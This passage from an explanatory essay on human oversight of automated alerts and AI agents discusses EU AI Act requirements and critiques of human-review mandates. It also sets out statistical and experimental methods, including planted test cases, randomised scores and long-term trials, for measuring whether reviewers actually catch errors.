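One objection is that people will learn to supervise agents, much as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to keep up. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also still limited, because the Polish colonoscopy study could not separate loss of skill from the effect of a heavier workload.

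People can oversee an agent in ways other than reviewing every step. Data & Society (2026), a research institute where Passi works, describes three forms of oversight from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory: setting the agent's task and permissions beforehand, watching it work, and reconstructing what it did afterwards. It considers all three necessary. For example, reconstructing the agent's work can reveal a mistake that a tired user approved, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible one.

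### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Many systems used in hiring, policing and public benefits are high-risk. The Act exempts military systems, and an ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system, and they should remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two people must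 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

As passed, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations may need to check which dates apply to their systems.

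These requirements address several known causes of failure, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a system could comply even if its reviewers miss most of its errors. Awareness of bias may also do little by itself, given how developers who knew about incidents behaved.

Banks (2026) objects in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the article focuses too narrowly on one person and one system. She argues that good oversight also depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people whom decisions affect. The missile-warning incidents fit her argument because officers at different command posts could call one another and compare what they saw.

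### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human review makes it easier for governments to justify adopting flawed systems. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the reviewer and leave the system in place.

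For example, a claimant in Michigan might reasonably have assumed that a fraud finding was more reliable because an investigator had been involved, even if the investigator had only reapplied the computer's faulty rule.

Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. That would be a much higher standard than naming a reviewer. It would be hard to meet for rare events, because a small trial might include too few to measure how often reviewers catch them.

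One reply is that people are in the loop for reasons besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including taking responsibility for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. A named reviewer gives that person someone to question. Under European data protection law, when an organisation is allowed to make a significant decision about someone entirely by computer, that person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

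This is a good reason to keep a person involved even where doing so doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. But it justifies only a reviewer who can explain the decision and has the power to change it. Without that power, the reviewer may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

Contesting a decision can also make it more accurate, because the affected person may have information the system lacks, as some of the claimants in Michigan did. But an appeal can't undo a missile launch, and it does little for people who never learn that a system played a part in the decision.

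## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are helping?

Even when events are too rare for a small trial, an organisation can learn a lot about its reviewers from other evidence, such as how they handle planted test cases or whether their decisions follow the score. But that evidence is narrower and doesn't show whether review prevents harm.

### How many events would a trial need?

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether review lowers the share of real events acted on from 95% to 85.5%, as the independent reviewer did in the million-case example. It randomly assigns cases either to automatic action on every alert or to human review. A standard formula gives the number of real events it needs in each arm:

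events per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and the 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial needs about 150 events per arm, or 1.5 million cases per arm at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. One person handling 20 alerts a day would need about three years to review the review arm's alerts.

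Comparing the system's alert with the reviewer's verdict on the same cases would need about 80 real events in total, instead of 300. Collecting that many would still require about 800,000 cases, and the comparison works only if the organisation finds out what happened after each dismissed alert.

A short record without mistakes is weak evidence too. If a reviewer misses a share *p* of events, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n* (the *rule of three*). A reviewer who has caught all of the last 30 events could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 events without a miss. For nuclear attacks, *n* is zero, so the rule gives no upper limit on the miss rate.

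When a side effect does not appear in a trial, drug safety researchers don't take that as proof that the drug never causes it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers who see "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, a hospital that never follows up dismissed alerts will find no mistakes among them, however many there are.

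### Asking for a judgment before showing the alert

An organisation can learn more from each case by recording the reviewer's judgment twice, once before they see the alert and again when they make the final decision. In the dermatology trial, comparing the two revealed both helpful and harmful changes of mind.

Comparing a reviewer's judgments before and after seeing a recommendation also helps to show whether the recommendation influenced the decision. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call a decision "yielding" if the person follows the recommendation after seeing it but would otherwise have gone against it. They call a decision "always aligned" if the person would have made the recommended decision anyway. Both count as agreement, but the recommendation changed only the yielding decision.

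If nobody changes a decision just to oppose the system, an organisation can work out how useful the yielding was:

average gain per yielding decision = change in accuracy ÷ change in agreement

Suppose that seeing the recommendation raises agreement from 70% to 80% of cases and accuracy by 2 percentage points. That is an average gain of 0.2 correct decisions (2 ÷ 10) for each decision that changed. If the decisions are yes-or-no, 60% of the changes followed good advice and 40% followed bad advice. The 2-point gain alone would not show how poorly reviewers chose when to yield.

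With this method, the first judgment is not independent if reviewers see only flagged cases, because they already know that the system raised an alert. The organisation would have to mix in some unflagged cases or collect judgments separately, as the Philadelphia hospital did when staff who had not seen any alerts named the patients who worried them. The second judgment may also be better simply because reviewers have looked twice. To measure this effect, the organisation could have reviewers take a second look at some randomly chosen cases before they see the alert.

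### Following up the alerts that reviewers dismiss

Some mistaken dismissals become apparent without an investigation. If a patient collapses, a hospital can check whether a reviewer had dismissed an alert about them, and it can do this for every patient at little cost. Fraud or an early cancer may stay hidden unless someone investigates, and investigating every dismissed alert is usually too expensive. The organisation can instead investigate a random sample. If staff picked the cases, they would probably pick the doubtful ones, which would make the reviewers look worse than they are.

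Researchers already sample hospital records at random to estimate how often care harms patients. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study that expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions. Its researchers calculated that 2,000 admissions would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

Mistaken dismissals can be much rarer than that. In the million-case example, the independent reviewer dismisses about 9,000 alerts, of which only 9 or 10 are real. A random sample of 2,000 of these dismissals would contain about two real alerts on average, and roughly one sample in eleven would contain none.

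The organisation could improve the estimate by investigating more of the dismissals that are most likely to be wrong. For example, it could investigate the 1,000 dismissed alerts with the highest scores and a random tenth of the other 8,000, counting each real event in the random tenth as ten. These roughly 1,800 investigations should find more of the mistakes than a simple random sample of the same size, provided that dismissed alerts with higher scores are still more likely to be real.

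For alerts that reviewers pass on, the difficulty is selective labels, because treatment may prevent the event and make a true alert look false.

### Planting test cases

Many airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software shows whether it had planted one. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

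In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Each screener had to see between 93 and 189 images, depending on the half-year, for about 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. Reaching 80%, which the researchers recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, took between 159 and 324 images.

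The number grew because screeners were finding more of the images and so differed less from one another. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognise images they had seen before.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%. An earlier study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another, so this much larger study is useful evidence that planted cases can identify better reviewers.

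But planted cases are a poor guide to how many real threats a screener would miss, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat on loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. An organisation could make its tests much more realistic by choosing more carefully where to plant the threats.

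The scores also leave out false positives. A screener who reported a threat in every bag would find every planted image. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-positive rate because the software gave only totals for the other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A hospital that plants true alerts should therefore also plant some convincing false alerts and measure how often reviewers dismiss them.

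Testers also have to keep the tests secret. In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local TSA staff had run at 40 airports. Grover (2016) told a US Senate committee, in *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*, that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had sometimes known about the local ones. Early results from a further round suggested that the gap had narrowed, and GAO's *Aviation Security* describes later steps to improve the tests. Grover also reported that some airports had sent in no data on planted images for a year or more, and that the TSA had not analysed the results nationally. If an agency plans to pool results from many sites because the events are rare, it has to make sure the sites report them.

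Planting too many cases can change the behaviour the organisation wants to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the million-case example, adding 100 planted true alerts would raise the share of alerts that appear real from 0.9% to 1.9%. Reviewers might then do better than they would without the tests, which would be useful if the planting were permanent but would make the results misleading if it stopped after the evaluation.

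Some kinds of review are also hard to test with planted cases. A nurse who visits the bedside will see that an invented patient is not there, so a planted record can test only how the nurse reads records. Someone must be able to withdraw a planted case before anyone acts on it. In November 1979, exercise data reached live missile-warning screens and caused a false alarm.

### Changing the score at random

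An organisation can find out how much a score influences reviewers, without waiting for any events, by showing different scores for similar cases and comparing the decisions. Deliberately showing a bad score would be unethical, but two equally good models often disagree about the same person, so the organisation can vary which model's score it shows.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a highly selective US university that used disagreements between two models. The researchers trained both models to predict who would be admitted, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose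 which model's score the admissions officers would see.

The officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher of two differing scores and 4.0% when they saw the lower. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently when the models disagreed more.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the score shown had little influence, and that their data rule out an effect larger than roughly one percentage point. But an increase of one point from 4.0% would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, so the experiment can't exclude an effect that many applicants would care about.

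It does show why agreement is a bad measure of influence. Officers admitted a steadily larger share of applicants as the displayed score rose. This could have been because they were following the score, or because strong applications tend both to impress officers and to get high scores. Only the random assignment could distinguish between the two explanations.

The officers had good reasons not to follow the score closely. They could read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off for admission. By contrast, the analysts who mostly followed an AI agent's randomly chosen preferences had heard its arguments. Organisations should therefore test their own reviewers with their own system.

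A score's weak influence on decisions is not always a good sign. The officers might have discounted small differences between scores or paid little attention to the score at all, and Lee and colleagues could not tell which. Their method also measures only whether decisions change, not whether they improve. A hospital that found its reviewers hardly responded to a sepsis score would still need to know whether the advice they were ignoring was good.

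### Measuring change over months of use

Results from a trial of a few weeks may not hold for a system that people will use for years. Reviewers may learn when to trust it, tire of its false alerts or lose the skill to work without it. Wang and Baiocchi looked at 274 trials of algorithmic advice published since 2023 and found that only 51 measured whether the effect changed with repeated use.

A July 2026 paper recommended that researchers estimate four effects. Suppose that after six months, reviewers who have never had alerts catch 70% of events, those seeing alerts for the first time catch 80%, those who have had them throughout catch 74%, and those who have just lost them after six months of use catch 65%.

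| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of alerts, against never having them | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Six months of alerts, against first use | 74 − 80 = −6 |
| Global | Six months of alerts, against never having them | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | Alerts just removed, against never having them | 65 − 70 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An organisation that saw only the 4-point gain from a trial would not know that most of the original benefit had disappeared, or that reviewers would do worse than before if the system failed.

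Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly dividing reviewers into groups. Some reviewers always have alerts, some never do, and others gain or lose them at different times. At each point, researchers can compare people who are new to the alerts, people who are used to them, people who have just lost them and people who have never had them. The group that never has alerts provides the comparison that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

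Trials that switch alerts on and off from case to case cannot separate these effects so easily, because every reviewer is partly used to the alerts. Wang and Baiocchi show how large the error could be if people gradually come to agree with a system more often, whether or not it is right. If the system is right 90% of the time and constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 percentage points, accuracy would rise by 16 points, because most of the extra agreement would be with correct advice. A long trial that showed alerts in a random half of cases would capture only 8 of those points. The Wisconsin bail trial also varied the score from case to case. A test there found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but it may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

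The main drawback of the staggered design is that it needs many reviewers. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, it estimated the global effect more precisely than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 reviewers, even when past use had a strong influence. When the influence was weak, it needed almost 3,700. The typical trial they found had 89. A single hospital might do better to compare just two groups, one with alerts and one without, and follow them for longer.

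The organisation would also see too few real events to compare so many groups. It could instead compare how the groups judge planted cases, since it can give each group the same number of them.

### Three numbers that can mislead

Organisations often have much simpler figures to hand, such as how often reviewers override alerts, how often they agree with them, and how many errors they catch. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. One examines them carefully, one dismisses nine out of ten at random, and one dismisses them all:

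| | Careful | Random | Dismisses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Errors caught (false alerts dismissed) | 895 | 855 | 950 |
| Real events dismissed | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| False alerts dismissed for each real event dismissed | 179 | 19 | 19 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same override and agreement rates. If the organisation counted only errors caught, the reviewer who dismisses every alert would rank first. Only the measures in the last two rows distinguish the careful reviewer from the others, and to calculate them the organisation must know which dismissed alerts were real.

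The benchmark for the last row is 19 false alerts dismissed for every real one. The alerts contain false and real ones in that ratio, so someone who dismissed them without looking would match it on average. A reviewer has to exceed it to show any skill at telling false alerts from real ones.

### A minimum record for each alert

An organisation can use most of these methods if it saves six things whenever someone reviews an alert:

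| What to save | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The score, and the version of the model that produced it | How the system would have done alone |
| The reviewer's first judgment, before seeing the score | How the person would have done alone |
| The final decision | Whether the person changed their mind, and in which direction |
| The reason for the decision | Whether the reviewer had evidence that the system lacked |
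| The time taken | Whether reviewers are speeding up or skipping checks |
| The outcome, and how anyone found out | Which decisions were right |

An organisation can use the first three items and the outcome to compare the system alone, the person alone and both together. Time is the easiest item to misread, because some alerts take only seconds to judge properly. A sudden fall in one reviewer's times is a reason to look at that person's decisions, but it doesn't prove carelessness.

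Staff should record unchecked outcomes as "unknown". If they record them as "no event", every dismissal that nobody investigated will count as a success. They also need a separate list of events for which the system raised no alert, since a record of alerts won't include them. They should label planted test cases in the stored data so that nobody mistakes them for real events or uses them to train the next version of the model.
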